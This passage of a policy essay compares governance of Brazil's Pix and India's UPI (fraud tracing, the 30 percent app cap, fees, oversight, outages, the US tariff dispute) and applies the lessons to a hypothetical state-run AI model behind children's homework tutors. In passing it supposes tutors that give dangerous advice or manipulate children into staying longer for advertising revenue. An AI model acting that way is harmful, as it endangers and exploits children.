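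MED follows stolen money forward from one account to the next, but the operator has to trace an answer back to the version that gave it, then find everyone else who used that version. If the tutor has 200,000 conversations a week and the faulty version gives dangerous advice in one in 5,000, 40 children a week receive it. If the company released the version on Monday and the father complained on Thursday evening, about 20 others may already have received dangerous advice.

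The company can replace a faulty hosted version within minutes if it has kept the previous one ready. The operator should be able to order the replacement, or make it itself if the company doesn't respond. A temporary block, like the 72-hour hold in Pix, would also work here. The tutor could refuse all questions about home experiments while the company investigates, but still help with other topics, such as fractions. If the alarm turned out to be false, a few children would have missed some help with chemistry.

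Tracing is much harder with the downloaded tutor. The company can keep the same records on its own servers, and a school can require this by contract, but the operator can't check them. The operator can't replace a faulty copy either, so it should at least keep a mailing list of builders who have downloaded each version to warn them about faults in the base model.

### Sharing warnings about abusive users

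Some users endanger others. An adult might pose as a child on one tutoring app to contact real children through its study groups, then move to another app when the first company bans him. A warning shared between companies could stop him sooner, as a fraud marking in DICT, the Pix key directory, helps a second bank recognise a fraudster.

The operator could limit abuse warnings the way Pix limits its fraud markings. The company that confirmed the abuse would have to ban the user, while other companies would see the warning and decide for themselves. Each warning should state the type of abuse and expire after a fixed time unless someone renews it with new evidence. Unlike Pix, the operator should have someone other than the accusing company hear appeals.

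Companies that share a list need a way to recognise the same person twice. DICT uses tax numbers, which Brazilians can't easily change. A tutoring app may have only an email address, and the banned adult can make a new one in a minute. The operator could require every user to prove their identity, but then 50,000 children would have to hand over identity documents so that companies could recognise a handful of adults. It would be better to ask for proof of identity only from adults who want to use features that put them in touch with children.

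Any shared directory can also leak. Banco Central do Brasil's *Banco Central comunica ocorrência em instituição* reported that an outsider had obtained information linked to Pix keys through faults at Acesso, a payment firm. The outsider didn't get passwords or payment details. A leaked list of children who had talked about hurting themselves would be far worse, and could harm some of them for years.

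For that reason, the operator shouldn't put children on a shared list. A twelve-year-old who types something vile into a tutor, perhaps because a friend dared him to, needs a response from that tutor or an adult he knows, not a record that follows him to the next app. False alarms are another reason to leave children off. If 50,000 children each use a tutor four times a week all year, they have about 10.4 million conversations. A check that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would flag about 1,040 of them by mistake.

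### What compensation can and can't repair

Stolen money is unusually easy to replace, because any R$1,000 is worth as much to Ana as the R$1,000 she lost. Some of the harm from an AI tutor can also be corrected. If the tutor teaches a child to add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, the company can send her a correct lesson the next day and refund the €5 her parents paid for the month.

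Money may help families harmed by the tutor, but it can't take back a secret revealed to another user, undo an injury from a home experiment, or return the term a child spent talking to a manipulative tutor instead of her friends. A public operator therefore has more reason than a central bank to check risky answers before they reach the user. Holding one in a hundred of the tutor's answers for a few seconds while a second model checks them would hardly bother anyone.

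If the family is owed money, the operator should make sure they get it before the company and the operator argue about who was at fault. The two could then divide the cost using the tests described above. If the fault came from the company's training data, the company would pay, and if the base model had it too, the operator would pay a share. If the tests didn't settle the question, they could pay half each, as British payment firms do.

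A small company may not have the money, but a fund could cover these claims if every builder of children's products paid into it. At five cents per child per month, the tutor company would pay €2,500 a month, or €30,000 a year. That would cover many refunds and perhaps a few modest injury claims, but the company would need insurance to cover a child's lifelong care. The operator could make the payment a condition of hosted access. A company that had downloaded the model would pay only if a contract or a law required it, so families using its tutor might have to sue.

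## Limiting the market share of the largest apps

If most of a country's children use the same homework tutor, one faulty version can harm far more of them than it could if ten companies shared the market. NPCI has tried to limit a similar risk in UPI. Since 2021 it has had a rule that no third-party app may carry more than 30 percent of UPI payments, but it keeps postponing the deadline for the two largest apps.

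### How the 30 percent cap works

NPCI announced the cap on 5 November 2020 in its circular *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2020). NPCI calculates an app's share of all UPI payments over the preceding three months, so one busy festival week won't put an app over the limit. Apps already over the cap got two years to comply. Google Pay and PhonePe each had about 40 percent at the time, according to The Quint's *NPCI Sets A Cap of 30% of Total UPI Transactions*.

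The details came in March 2021, in NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021). A payment counts only towards the payer's app. If Alice pays Bob from PhonePe and he receives the money in Google Pay, it counts for PhonePe, so an app can sign up as many shops as it likes to receive money. The duties of an app and its sponsor bank grow as the app approaches the cap:

| Share of payments | What the app and its sponsor bank must do |
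|---|---|
| 25 to 27 percent | Acknowledge a warning from NPCI |
| 27.1 to 30 percent | Give NPCI evidence of what they are doing to stay under the cap |
| Above 30 percent | Stop signing up new users |

NPCI can relax the last step, normally for up to six months, by letting the app accept up to half of the people who try to join. If the app ignores the rules, NPCI can penalise it or block its new registrations in the central system. Existing users can keep making payments, even if they change phones. The procedure includes a sample message that apologises to people the app turns away and promises to tell them when they can join.

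NPCI expected an app's share to fall naturally once new users joined other apps. That could take years, even if UPI keeps growing by 21 percent a year. PhonePe had a 45.1 percent share in October. If it signed up no new users and its existing users made as many payments as before, its share would take a little over two years to fall to 30 percent. If those users made 10 percent more payments each year, it would take more than four years.

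### Two deferrals and probably a third

In December 2022, a month before the first deadline, NPCI extended it to the end of 2024. In its circular, *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022), NPCI cited UPI's "present usage and future potential" and said that other banks and apps needed to reach more customers. Two years later, NPCI moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. It cited only "various factors", according to Telangana Today's *NPCI extends 30% volume cap deadline for UPI apps* (2025).

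NPCI had not decided by 30 November 2026 whether to extend the deadline again. A person with knowledge of the matter expected an extension of less than two years, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026). NPCI might also raise the cap, but PhonePe's share would exceed even a cap of 40 percent.

### What the market shares show

The two largest apps have lost some ground since 2024, according to the NPCI data that Business Standard reported:

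| | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| All other apps | 14.9% | 23.0% |
| Sum of the two leaders' squared shares | 3,674 | 3,052 |

The last row shows most of the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration that adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. In October 2026, PhonePe contributed 45.1², or about 2,034 points, and Google Pay contributed 31.9², or about 1,018. The other apps add little, since an app with an 8 percent share contributes only 64. American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

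UPI could exceed that level even if every app obeyed the cap. Three apps with 30 percent each and a fourth with 10 percent would score 2,800. The cap would therefore stop one app from dominating but could still leave three apps handling 90 percent of transactions.

The index does not account for who owns the apps. Super.money, one of the fastest-growing small apps, belongs to the online retailer Flipkart. Walmart controls both Flipkart and PhonePe, so a customer who moves from PhonePe to super.money lowers the index without leaving the Walmart group. The index also does not account for the size of the market. PhonePe carried roughly 8 billion payments in October 2024 and would have carried about 11 billion in November 2026 at its October share, so an outage at PhonePe would now disrupt more payments than two years earlier.

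The index also cannot show why shares change. The two leaders' combined share rose from 80 percent in 2021 to 86 percent in May 2024, according to Outlook Business, so the announcement of a cap did not visibly restrain them for more than three years. The RBI had good reasons to act against Paytm Payments Bank, but its order probably caused some of that rise. The top three apps had 95.2 percent in January 2024, of which Paytm had about 13, leaving about 82 for PhonePe and Google Pay. By May, Paytm had lost about five points and the two leaders had gained about four.

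The later decline is due more to new competitors. Navi and super.money together won a 5.5 percent share in about two years. NPCI approved 20 companies as third-party apps in 2024 and has planned to let smaller apps offer some features early or exclusively. It also invested in its own app, BHIM, whose share grew fivefold to 1 percent.

### PhonePe's case against the cap

NPCI's *UPI balances consumer experience with growth outlook with a 30% volume cap* (2020) justified the cap as a way to "address the risks" as UPI grew. The obvious risk is that a very large app stops working, as PhonePe did for about a day in 2020. If all of PhonePe's users switched to other apps during an outage, those apps would have to handle 82 percent more payments than usual. A dominant app could also push its own loans and insurance on its users, and NPCI would find it hard to punish the app.

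PhonePe's founders reject both concerns. Sameer Nigam, the chief executive, argued in October 2026 that PhonePe's size doesn't keep anyone out, because UPI has 450 million users and another 600 million Indians have yet to join. His co-founder Rahul Chari called systemic risk "a solved engineering problem" and said that people can easily replace one app with another.

They have a point about entry. Navi and super.money grew from nothing while PhonePe had nearly half the market, and Paytm's users moved quickly when they had to. But both newcomers had wealthy backers, and it's much easier to replace an app over several weeks than during an outage. Alice can switch immediately only if she has already set up a second app. Chari's argument would be more convincing if most users had set one up.

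In July 2026 PhonePe's rivals Paytm, super.money and CRED were among several companies that wrote to NPCI about a plan to let shops save a customer's preferred UPI ID or linked bank account. They warned that customers would stay with whichever app they chose first, according to *Paytm (NSE: PAYTM) and Meta-Backed CRED Push Back* (Prior, 2026). The plan would make each payment a few seconds faster. But most shoppers would presumably save an ID from PhonePe or Google Pay, so the plan would strengthen the two apps that NPCI wants to restrain.

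### Why the cap came too late

Two apps already exceeded the cap when NPCI announced it. NPCI can technically block them from registering new users, but that would have meant turning away people who wanted to use UPI when NPCI wanted as many new users as possible. For both apps to comply today, the other apps would have to raise their combined share from 23 percent to at least 40 percent. NPCI can't make customers like those other apps, and if they are slow or unreliable, the cap will mainly annoy people.

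Each deferral also makes the next deadline less believable. If PhonePe had prepared for the cap by spending less on winning customers, it would have lost business for nothing in both 2022 and 2024. A company that expects another extension has good reason to keep growing, and the bigger it gets, the more people NPCI would upset by enforcing the rule.

### Free payments and the postponed fee

India abolished fees on merchants' UPI payments in January 2020. This helped UPI spread to small shops but left apps with little direct income from payments. They had to earn money in other ways, such as selling loans or insurance, which is easier for an app with hundreds of millions of users. Soon after NPCI announced the cap, Inc42's *Transaction Cap On UPI Apps* argued that payment apps had very little incentive to innovate without merchant fees.

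UPI is free to use. The industry estimates that running it costs about Rs 200 billion a year, mostly paid by banks and payment companies, according to *The art and science behind UPI transaction fee* (Mondal, 2026). A parliamentary committee found that the government's subsidy of Rs 20 billion covered only about 11 percent of operating costs. It warned that free payments could hold back spending on security and on expansion into smaller cities, and recommended tiered fees.

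In September 2026 NPCI announced a fee of 0.4 percent on merchant payments above Rs 2,000, capped at Rs 300. It expected 96 percent of merchant payments to stay free, according to Business Standard's *UPI pads up at the crease* (2026). Payments between individuals would also stay free. A shop selling a phone for Rs 10,000 would pay Rs 40. Under the split in The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026), Rs 16 of that would go to the customer's bank, Rs 12 to the payment gateway, Rs 8 to the UPI app and Rs 4 to the app's sponsor bank.

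The fee was due to start on 15 October, but two days earlier NPCI postponed it until after the Diwali festival on 8 November, as VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026) reported. NPCI cited the festive season. Traders had also complained to the finance minister, and opposition politicians had called the fee a tax. Supporters expect the fee to give smaller apps money to attract customers. It still hadn't started on 30 November, which is one reason NPCI may defer the cap again.

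But the fees would give the largest apps far more than small ones. Apps would receive Rs 200 of every Rs 1,000 collected. If they split this in proportion to their share of payments, PhonePe would get about Rs 90, Google Pay Rs 64 and an app with 3 percent of payments Rs 6. A small app could show investors that new customers bring in some income, but PhonePe could easily outspend it.

Investors already favour the leading firms. Payment companies have raised about $5.8 billion since 2021, and five of them, including PhonePe, took two-thirds of it, according to data in Business Standard. The fee would probably do more to help small apps survive than to help them catch up. NPCI could change this by paying every app a higher rate on its first few million payments each month, which would matter a lot to a small app but hardly at all to PhonePe.

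### How Brazil kept the market more open

Brazil's central bank required large financial institutions to offer Pix from the start, before any private app could dominate it, so most of their customers could use it in an app they already had. More than 700 institutions were ready when Pix opened. The central bank also lets participating institutions charge businesses for Pix payments, so a small participant can earn something from each shop it signs up.

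Pix's common directory makes it easier to change banks. Ana can move her phone number key to a new bank, and her friends can still pay her at the same number. A UPI ID usually ends in a code tied to the app or its sponsor bank, so someone who changes apps often gets a new ID.

The BCB also delayed a potential rival to Pix. In June 2020 WhatsApp, which had about 120 million users in Brazil, launched payments there using Visa and Mastercard. Eight days later the BCB ordered the two card companies to suspend the service, saying it needed to assess the effects on competition, efficiency and privacy. Pix opened in November. The BCB authorised WhatsApp transfers between individuals in March 2021, and they began that May. Businesses couldn't take payments in the app until 2023.

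The suspension gave Pix a head start over WhatsApp, which could have signed up much of the country within months. It also meant that the BCB had blocked a competitor shortly before launching its own product. The BCB's concerns about competition were reasonable, but a regulator without its own payment system would have been easier to trust with that decision. India was less strict and let WhatsApp join UPI with a limit on its number of users.

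Pix has no market-share cap like India's. Payment institutions send half of all Pix payments, but one firm could still be dominant, because this group includes both Nubank, which has more than 100 million customers in Brazil, and hundreds of much smaller companies. The figure also doesn't show each firm's share, so it can't be used to calculate a concentration index to compare with UPI's.

PhonePe can serve customers of almost any Indian bank, so it can win nearly half of all UPI payments without holding their money. Nubank mostly handles Pix payments from accounts that people keep with it, and many Brazilians also have accounts elsewhere. But if Nubank's app fails, its customers can't spend their Nubank balance through another bank's app unless they have already linked the accounts, whereas PhonePe users can reach the same bank account through another UPI app.

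### When one tutor has most of the children

The operator of a public model could copy the UPI cap by stopping any tutor company with more than 30 percent of users from signing up new children. But the company could put those children on a private model instead, so the cap might reduce the operator's influence over the largest tutor company without reducing that company's market share.

The operator would also have trouble measuring the market. A company might have 60 percent of the children who use tutors on the hosted model but only 5 percent of all children who use an AI tutor. The operator can count the children on the hosted model from its own records, but it would need surveys or a law that makes other companies report their numbers to count all children who use an AI tutor. It can't count children who use a downloaded copy unless the company running that copy reports them.

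Rules based on the number of users would work better at first than limits on market share. Before launch, the operator could announce that any tutoring app with more than 100,000 children must keep a second hosting provider ready and release each new version gradually. Suppose an app has 500,000 children who each use it four times a week, and a new version gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 5,000. It would give dangerous advice about 400 times in the first week if every child got it at once, but about four times if only 1 percent of them did. A gradual release limits the damage from a popular app without turning any child away.

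Gradual release doesn't address market power. A company whose app serves most of the country's pupils could raise prices, or resist a new rule by threatening to leave. If the operator wants a cap on market share to prevent this, it should publish the cap before launch but apply it only once the market reaches a certain size, since the first tutoring app to launch will have 100 percent of the users on its first day.

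### Hosts and chip suppliers

A market with many tutors can still depend on a single company. Suppose ten tutors each serve 10 percent of the children, so the index is 1,000. If eight of them use one hosting provider and two use another, the index for hosting is 80² + 20², or 6,800. A failure at the larger provider would stop eight tutors at once. If both providers buy from the same chip supplier, the index for chips is 10,000.

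A cap on builders' market share addresses neither problem. If the operator runs all the servers, it is a monopoly host by design, just as NPCI is the only operator of UPI's switch. It could give an accredited second host a copy of the model and practise moving traffic there. It should also let builders move their fine-tuned models, but only between accredited hosts, so that it can still withdraw those models.

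Chips are harder to replace because few suppliers make anything comparable to the Nvidia chips in the Alps computer, which trained Switzerland's Apertus. A public operator probably can't limit Nvidia's market share, but it can make sure the model also runs on another company's chips, perhaps more slowly. It should test this regularly, because a backup that has never served real users may not work when they need it.

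### Moving between tutors

Families need a way to leave a dominant tutor without their child starting again. In October 2025 NPCI told UPI apps to let customers move recurring payments from one app to another. The operator could similarly require every tutor to export a child's progress in a common format. If a girl has mastered adding fractions but struggles with division, her next tutor should have that information from the first lesson.

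The export should also include settings such as her reading level and the daily time limit her parents chose. Otherwise she might lose the 45-minute limit just by changing tutors. It shouldn't include full conversations by default, because she may have told the first tutor things the second doesn't need to know. Her parents should approve the transfer, and the first company should delete its copy if they ask.

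A common format would also make it easier for the operator to penalize companies, just as the RBI could penalize Paytm more easily because other banks were ready to take over its users. If the 50,000 children using a tutoring company can move to another within a day, the company can't rely on the disruption to them to protect it from suspension.

### Who pays for running the model

At the volume of November 2026, UPI's estimated running costs come to less than one rupee per payment, but India still hasn't settled who should pay them. The RBI raised the question in a 2022 discussion paper, where it saw little justification for a free service unless the infrastructure was a public good. A public model's operator should decide who pays before launch, because every answer uses computing power and builders will resist a charge once they are used to free access.

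Free access to the model could also reward companies that manipulate children. If companies pay nothing for the model, they may compete by making their tutoring apps free to families and earning money from advertising. Advertisers pay more when children spend longer in an app, so these companies would have a reason to break the rule against manipulating children into staying. The operator could ban advertising in children's tutors, but it would then have to make sure honest companies can afford to charge parents very little.

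A modest price with a free allowance would help limit the largest apps' market share. Suppose the operator charges €0.50 for every 1,000 answers and gives each company 500,000 free answers a month. If each child has four conversations a week with 20 answers in each, a tutoring app with 1,000 children uses about 347,000 answers a month and pays nothing. An app with 50,000 children uses about 17.3 million and pays about €8,400 a month, or 17 cents per child.

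The allowance is worth at most €250 a month to any company, however large. India's planned fee also has a free tier, but that tier depends on the size of each payment, so it gives a small app no advantage over PhonePe. The operator would have to check who owns each company, or a large company could split into 35 small ones and pay nothing.

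## Holding the operator to account

The BCB can exclude a firm from Pix and NPCI can stop an app from adding new users, so someone must be able to question, correct or overrule them. Brazil relies mainly on public law for this, while India relies mainly on a regulator.

| Who can step in | BCB and Pix | NPCI and UPI |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Congress can change the BCB's powers, and senators question its president | Parliament can change the 2007 payments law |
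| Regulator | None above the BCB | The RBI can inspect NPCI, give it orders and withdraw its authorisation |
| Owner | The federal state | Mostly banks |
| Auditor | The federal audit court | Company auditors and RBI inspectors |
| Courts | Can hear challenges to rules and decisions | Can hear challenges to the RBI, and probably to NPCI |
| Public's right to documents | Covers the BCB | Doesn't cover NPCI, in NPCI's view |

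### How Brazil oversees the BCB

Congress gave the BCB its authority over payment systems, mainly through laws from 2001 and 2013. A 2021 law made the BCB formally autonomous. Brazil's president can't dismiss a director over a policy disagreement, and needs the Senate's consent to remove one for persistently poor performance. In return, the head of the BCB must explain its decisions to the Senate twice a year. Those hearings deal mostly with inflation and financial stability, so senators are unlikely to spend much time on Pix's manuals.

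The BCB also publishes many of the proposals its board votes on, with reasons and data, though it chooses which figures to publish. Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto do BC 105/2025* (2025), the proposal to trace stolen money further, disclosed that the return mechanism had recovered about R$1.4 billion between its launch in 2021 and June 2025. Fraud losses in 2024 alone were about R$4.9 billion, so a reader can see that the old mechanism was failing most victims.

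Courts can overrule the BCB, though they have been reluctant to interfere with Pix as a whole. In 2021 a residents' association asked a federal court to suspend the Pix rules because criminals were using the system for scams and kidnappings. The judge refused an urgent order, which was sensible because a suspension would have cut off more than 117 million registered users. In *Petição 446/2022-BCB/PGBC* (2022), the BCB's lawyers Rocha, Maia and colleagues argued that consumer law didn't apply, because people who use Pix are customers of their banks and have no contract with the BCB. This argument is troubling because it would leave users with little standing to challenge the body that writes the rules.

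Rocha and colleagues also argued that the association couldn't bring this kind of suit against rules that were general and abstract, like a law. Three years later, the BCB described the same regulation as essentially a contract to explain why no impact assessment was needed. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and each spared the BCB a form of review.

The federal audit court (TCU) certifies the BCB's accounts every year, which gives the court's staff access to some of the BCB's systems. In 2025 a prosecutor questioned how the BCB had ended the liquidation of two banks, Econômico and Nacional. The court's staff used their access to obtain an internal BCB report on the debts of banks that failed in the 1990s, according to the TCU's *Acórdão Nº 2655/2025* (2025). The case had nothing to do with Pix, but it shows that an auditor with standing access doesn't have to rely on what the BCB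 decides to send.

### How India oversees NPCI

NPCI's shareholders are mostly banks, including several that the Indian state owns. These banks have good reason to want a cheap and reliable network, but less reason to protect the apps that compete with them for customers. NPCI also has its own app, BHIM, which competes with the apps it regulates.

The RBI is the stronger check on NPCI. Under the Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007, nobody may run a payment system in India without the RBI's authorisation. The RBI can demand NPCI's documents, inspect its offices and order it to change its conduct. It could also withdraw NPCI's authorisation, though NPCI could appeal to the central government. The RBI is very unlikely to shut down a system that carries most of the country's payments, so in practice its power to give orders matters more.

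In May 2025 a new six-member Payments Regulatory Board took over the RBI's work under the Act. The RBI's governor chairs it and has a casting vote, and the government nominates three of the members. This gives elected politicians more influence over payments than they had before, though their influence over NPCI is indirect.

Ordinary citizens have less power to hold NPCI to account. India's Right to Information Act covers bodies that the government owns, controls or substantially finances, and NPCI has long maintained that it isn't one of them. That position is disputable, since state-owned banks are among NPCI's shareholders and the RBI has control over it. Citizens can still ask the RBI for information it can legally obtain from NPCI, but this is slower, and the RBI can refuse.

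A Supreme Court case about UPI data exposed another gap. In 2020 the MP Binoy Viswam asked the court to make the RBI and NPCI stop companies such as Google, Amazon and WhatsApp from sharing UPI users' data with their parent companies. The RBI replied that NPCI was responsible for making the apps comply with UPI's rules, and that data privacy was a matter for the government. The case doesn't appear to have reached a final judgment. Parliament passed a general data protection law in 2023, and its main duties for companies are due to apply by May 2027.

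### One body as rule-writer, operator and judge

Duarte (2025), in a presentation for the BCB, says the central bank has a "twofold role" in Pix. It runs the settlement system and the databases, and it owns the rulebook. The BCB has at least two more roles. It supervises the participants as financial institutions and judges whether they have broken Pix's rules.

The conflict was clearest in the first penalty manual, from 2020. The head of the BCB's competition department decided each case. A firm that lost could appeal to the director in charge of that department, who had proposed the manual to the board and whose decision was final. A firm could therefore go through both stages without being heard by anyone outside the chain of command that had written the penalties.

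In 2025 Banco Central do Brasil (BCB) moved these cases to Derad, its department for failing banks and sanctions. It told the Pix Forum that the purpose was to give the judge the necessary impartiality. This is an improvement because officials who draft a rule tend to read it as they meant it, while a firm has only the wording to go by. Someone who took no part in the drafting is more likely to notice when the wording differs from the intended meaning.

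Still, Derad belongs to the institution that owns Pix. If appeals still end with a director who helps to write the rules, the BCB has separated only the first stage from rule-writing. The board can also keep cases away from Derad altogether, as it did in Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB 546* (2026), the amnesty for early failures to trace stolen money. The amnesty was reasonable, but the board that granted it also writes the rules.

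The BCB also mixes these roles in its wider banking cases. *Ata da Quadragésima Quarta Sessão de Julgamento* (Banco Central do Brasil, 2025), the July minutes of its sanctions committee, lists the director of supervision as the committee's president and the head of Derad as a member. But a bank in these cases can appeal to a council outside the BCB, where half the members come from government and half from the financial industry. Brazil could send Pix appeals to a similar body without taking Pix away from the BCB.

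An internal court would not hold the operator to account, because the penalty manual applies only to firms that take part in Pix or are joining it. If DICT gives a bank the wrong account details, or SPI fails for an afternoon, Derad has nobody to judge. The injured bank has to complain to its own regulator or take that regulator to court.

### The American complaint about Pix

These conflicts became part of a trade dispute in July 2025, when the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) began investigating Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets the United States retaliate against unreasonable or discriminatory foreign policies that burden American commerce. The investigation also covered ethanol, deforestation, corruption and other subjects.

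*US Tariffs Target Brazil's Pix, Raising Stakes for Card Networks* (2026) reports USTR's finding that the BCB has a conflict of interest when it both operates and regulates Pix without adequate procedural safeguards. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, lists four features that USTR objected to: large institutions have to join, banking apps have to display Pix prominently, individuals pay nothing, and what businesses pay is capped.

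American card companies have a lot at stake. According to The Next Web (2026), Pix accounted for around 42 percent of online purchases in Brazil in 2025, narrowly more than credit cards. Pix costs merchants an average of 0.33 percent of a sale, compared with 2.34 percent for a credit card. Musat reported in the trade publication The Paypers that Mastercard's Brazilian business had made the same complaint about the BCB.

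The Government of Brazil replied on 1 July 2026 in its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026), arguing that USTR had found no rule that singled out American firms and no American firm shut out of the market. Google Pay had been the largest company starting Pix payments for customers, and Visa had permission to do the same. Brazil also pointed out that the US Federal Reserve runs an instant payment service, FedNow, while regulating banks. A BCB director, quoted by Dunya News, added that the central bank had stepped in only after repeated private attempts to build such a system fell short.

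Brazil answers the charge of discrimination well, but a rule that applies regardless of nationality can still favour the product of the body that wrote it. Every large bank has to display Pix at least as prominently as competing services, and only the BCB's payment system gains from this rule. The comparison with FedNow also has limits, which Brazil partly acknowledges. American banks can choose whether to join FedNow, and under a 1980 law the Federal Reserve is expected to recover the cost of its payment services through fees.

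On 15 July, USTR (2026) announced a 25 percent tariff on most Brazilian goods, which took effect a week later. USTR's *Fact Sheet* listed exceptions, including beef, orange juice and aircraft. On 25 November, USTR proposed a 10 percent tariff on aircraft and higher duties on sugar. Shares in the aircraft maker Embraer fell by about 6 percent (Vargas, *US Proposes 10% Tariff on Brazilian Jets*, 2026). Brazil's government accused Washington of trying to interfere in Pix (Brandão, *Brasil critica possível novo tarifaço dos Estados Unidos*, 2026) and said it would not give in (Panamerican Dispatch, *Trump Weaponizes Tariffs Against PIX, Brazil's Instant Payment System*, 2026). The dispute is still open, and the public can comment on the sugar duty until 30 December (The Rio Times, *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar*, 2026).

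A tariff is a poor way to fix the BCB's conflict of interest. It hurts sugar growers and aircraft workers, who have no say over Pix. Brazil could satisfy some of the US demands by making Pix less prominent or more expensive, while leaving the BCB as rule-writer, operator and judge. The pressure may also have made reform harder, because a Brazilian government that separated those roles now would seem to be yielding to the United States.

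American AI companies would have a complaint much like Mastercard's if a state owned and ran an AI model, wrote the rules for homework tutors and required schools to buy tutors built on that model. The state would be in a better position to answer the complaint if schools could buy any tutor that passed tests run by someone other than the state.

### India's abandoned plan for rival operators

India once planned to put competitive pressure on NPCI. In August 2020 the RBI invited companies to set up rival operators for retail payments, each with at least Rs 5 billion of capital. Groups that included Reliance, Tata, Amazon, Google and Facebook applied. Bank unions objected to giving foreign technology companies so much control over payments and payment data. In 2023 a deputy governor of the RBI said the applicants had offered nothing innovative, and the RBI shelved the plan.

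A second operator would have given banks an alternative when NPCI performed badly or wrote an unfair rule. It would also have given the RBI a benchmark for a payment network's costs and failure rate. But the applicants included companies that already had a strong position in payment apps. If Google had become part-owner of an operator, it would have helped write the rules for Google Pay's competitors, which would have created another conflict of interest.

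### The UPI outages of March and April 2025

People across India couldn't pay when UPI faltered on the evening of 26 March 2025, and had no rival network to fall back on. Payments failed again a few days later, around the end of the financial year, and failed intermittently for about five hours on 12 April.

In its public notices, NPCI mentioned little beyond "intermittent technical issues". The Indian press later reported on an analysis of the April failure that NPCI had sent to banks. When a payment seems stuck, a bank can check with NPCI whether it went through. On 12 April some banks sent huge numbers of these requests, including requests about old payments, and overloaded the switch. This kind of overload makes itself worse, because slower payments lead to more requests. NPCI told the public much less about the cause of the March failure.

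NPCI made changes quickly. It told banks to wait at least 90 seconds before first checking a payment's status, and to check no more than three times, preferably within two hours. It also required banks to have independent auditors review how their systems used the network. From June, it gave banks 15 seconds to respond to a payment request, down from 30. By then, the finance minister had called NPCI and other officials to a meeting and asked them to make UPI more resilient.

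The limits were sensible, but NPCI was explaining its own failure, and it blamed banks for sending too many requests. An outside investigator would also have asked why the switch accepted them all, since DICT in Brazil had been limiting excessive lookups for years. The RBI doesn't appear to have published its own inquiry. Airlines and railways in many countries have to accept an independent investigation after a serious accident, and the same requirement could reasonably apply to a system that hundreds of millions of Indians use.

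### When the operator decides what a model may say

Unlike a payment operator, the operator of a public AI model has a great deal of influence over what people think, because it decides how the model answers questions about history, religion and the government itself.

Suppose an education minister wants the homework tutor to stop telling children that an earlier government jailed journalists. If the ministry owns the model and writes its rules, one official can add a sentence to the operator's instructions, and by that evening the hosted tutor would stop mentioning the jailings to every child who uses it. The company that built the tutor couldn't override the sentence, because the operator has reserved the highest level of instruction for rules such as the ban on manipulating children. The minister could therefore use the same power that protects children to censor what they learn.

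A quick change of this kind has already happened at xAI, a private company. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and then began publishing them. Governments also make demands about what models say. China's 2023 rules require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

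Builders' freedom to leave weakens the operator's penalties, but it also protects users, because parents who distrust the public model can choose a tutor built on another one. Open weights help too, because a minister can't alter copies that people have already downloaded. Both protections weaken if state schools require every pupil to use the hosted model.

### Separating the jobs

One remedy is to divide the operator's work among four bodies:

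| Job | Who could do it | What it must leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Own the model and run the servers | A public company | What the model says on disputed subjects |
| Write the rules | A board with fixed terms | Testing and individual cases |
| Test the model and the tutors | An institute with its own budget | Rules and penalties |
| Judge disputes | A tribunal | Everything else |

The education minister would then have to persuade the board to change the rule in public. But four bodies offer little protection if the minister appoints the people who run all of them. Staggered terms help. If the board has nine members and one seat falls vacant each year, a government that lasts four years appoints only four. The bodies also need budgets that a minister can't cut after an unwelcome decision.

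The board should publish each change to the rules before it takes effect, with the old wording, the new wording, the reasons and the name of whoever asked for it. The BCB's published votes are a good precedent for publishing the reasons. Publishing the wording isn't enough for a model, though, because the operator could leave the rules alone and still remove documents about the jailed journalists from the training data, or fine-tune the model on lessons that never mention them.

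The testing institute therefore has to compare how each version behaves. It could write 1,000 pairs of questions that differ only in which of two parties they name, and have graders who don't know which version they are reading mark which party gets the kinder answer. If the model treats the parties equally, each should get the kinder answer about 500 times. A split at least as uneven as 560 to 440 would occur by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 such tests, provided the pairs are independent. The institute should also count refusals, since a model can mislead children by refusing to discuss one party's record.

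An accurate tutor can get an uneven score. If one government jailed journalists and the other didn't, the tutor will describe them differently. The test is better at detecting a change between versions than at deciding which version is fair. To judge fairness, the institute needs historians from outside the government. It also needs the operator to keep every old version available for comparison.

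### Appeals for builders and a voice for families

A builder should be able to appeal to the tribunal against a failed test, a suspension or a new rule that exceeds the board's powers. The appeal has to be quick. At the prices used earlier, a suspended tutor company loses about €8,300 a day, so winning after six months would come too late for a firm with six employees. The tribunal could decide within three working days whether the suspension should continue, and give a full decision within a month. It should also be able to order the operator to pay compensation, because otherwise the operator loses no money when it suspends a builder carelessly.

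The law that creates the public model should give users, including families, the right to take complaints about the model itself to the tribunal. Otherwise, the operator could say that parents have a contract with the tutor company and should complain to it. The BCB made a similar argument when it told a court that Pix users have a relationship with their banks and none with the central bank. A parent who noticed the missing journalists would have a better chance of being heard than a company that depends on the operator for its licence to connect.

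Users also need a say before the rules are final. The Pix Forum includes associations that represent payers, but it's advisory and the BCB chairs it. The model's board could reserve seats for parents, teachers and older pupils, and pay them for their time, since companies can send full-time staff and parents can't. The board should have to reply in writing to any proposal they jointly support.

### What an outside auditor can learn

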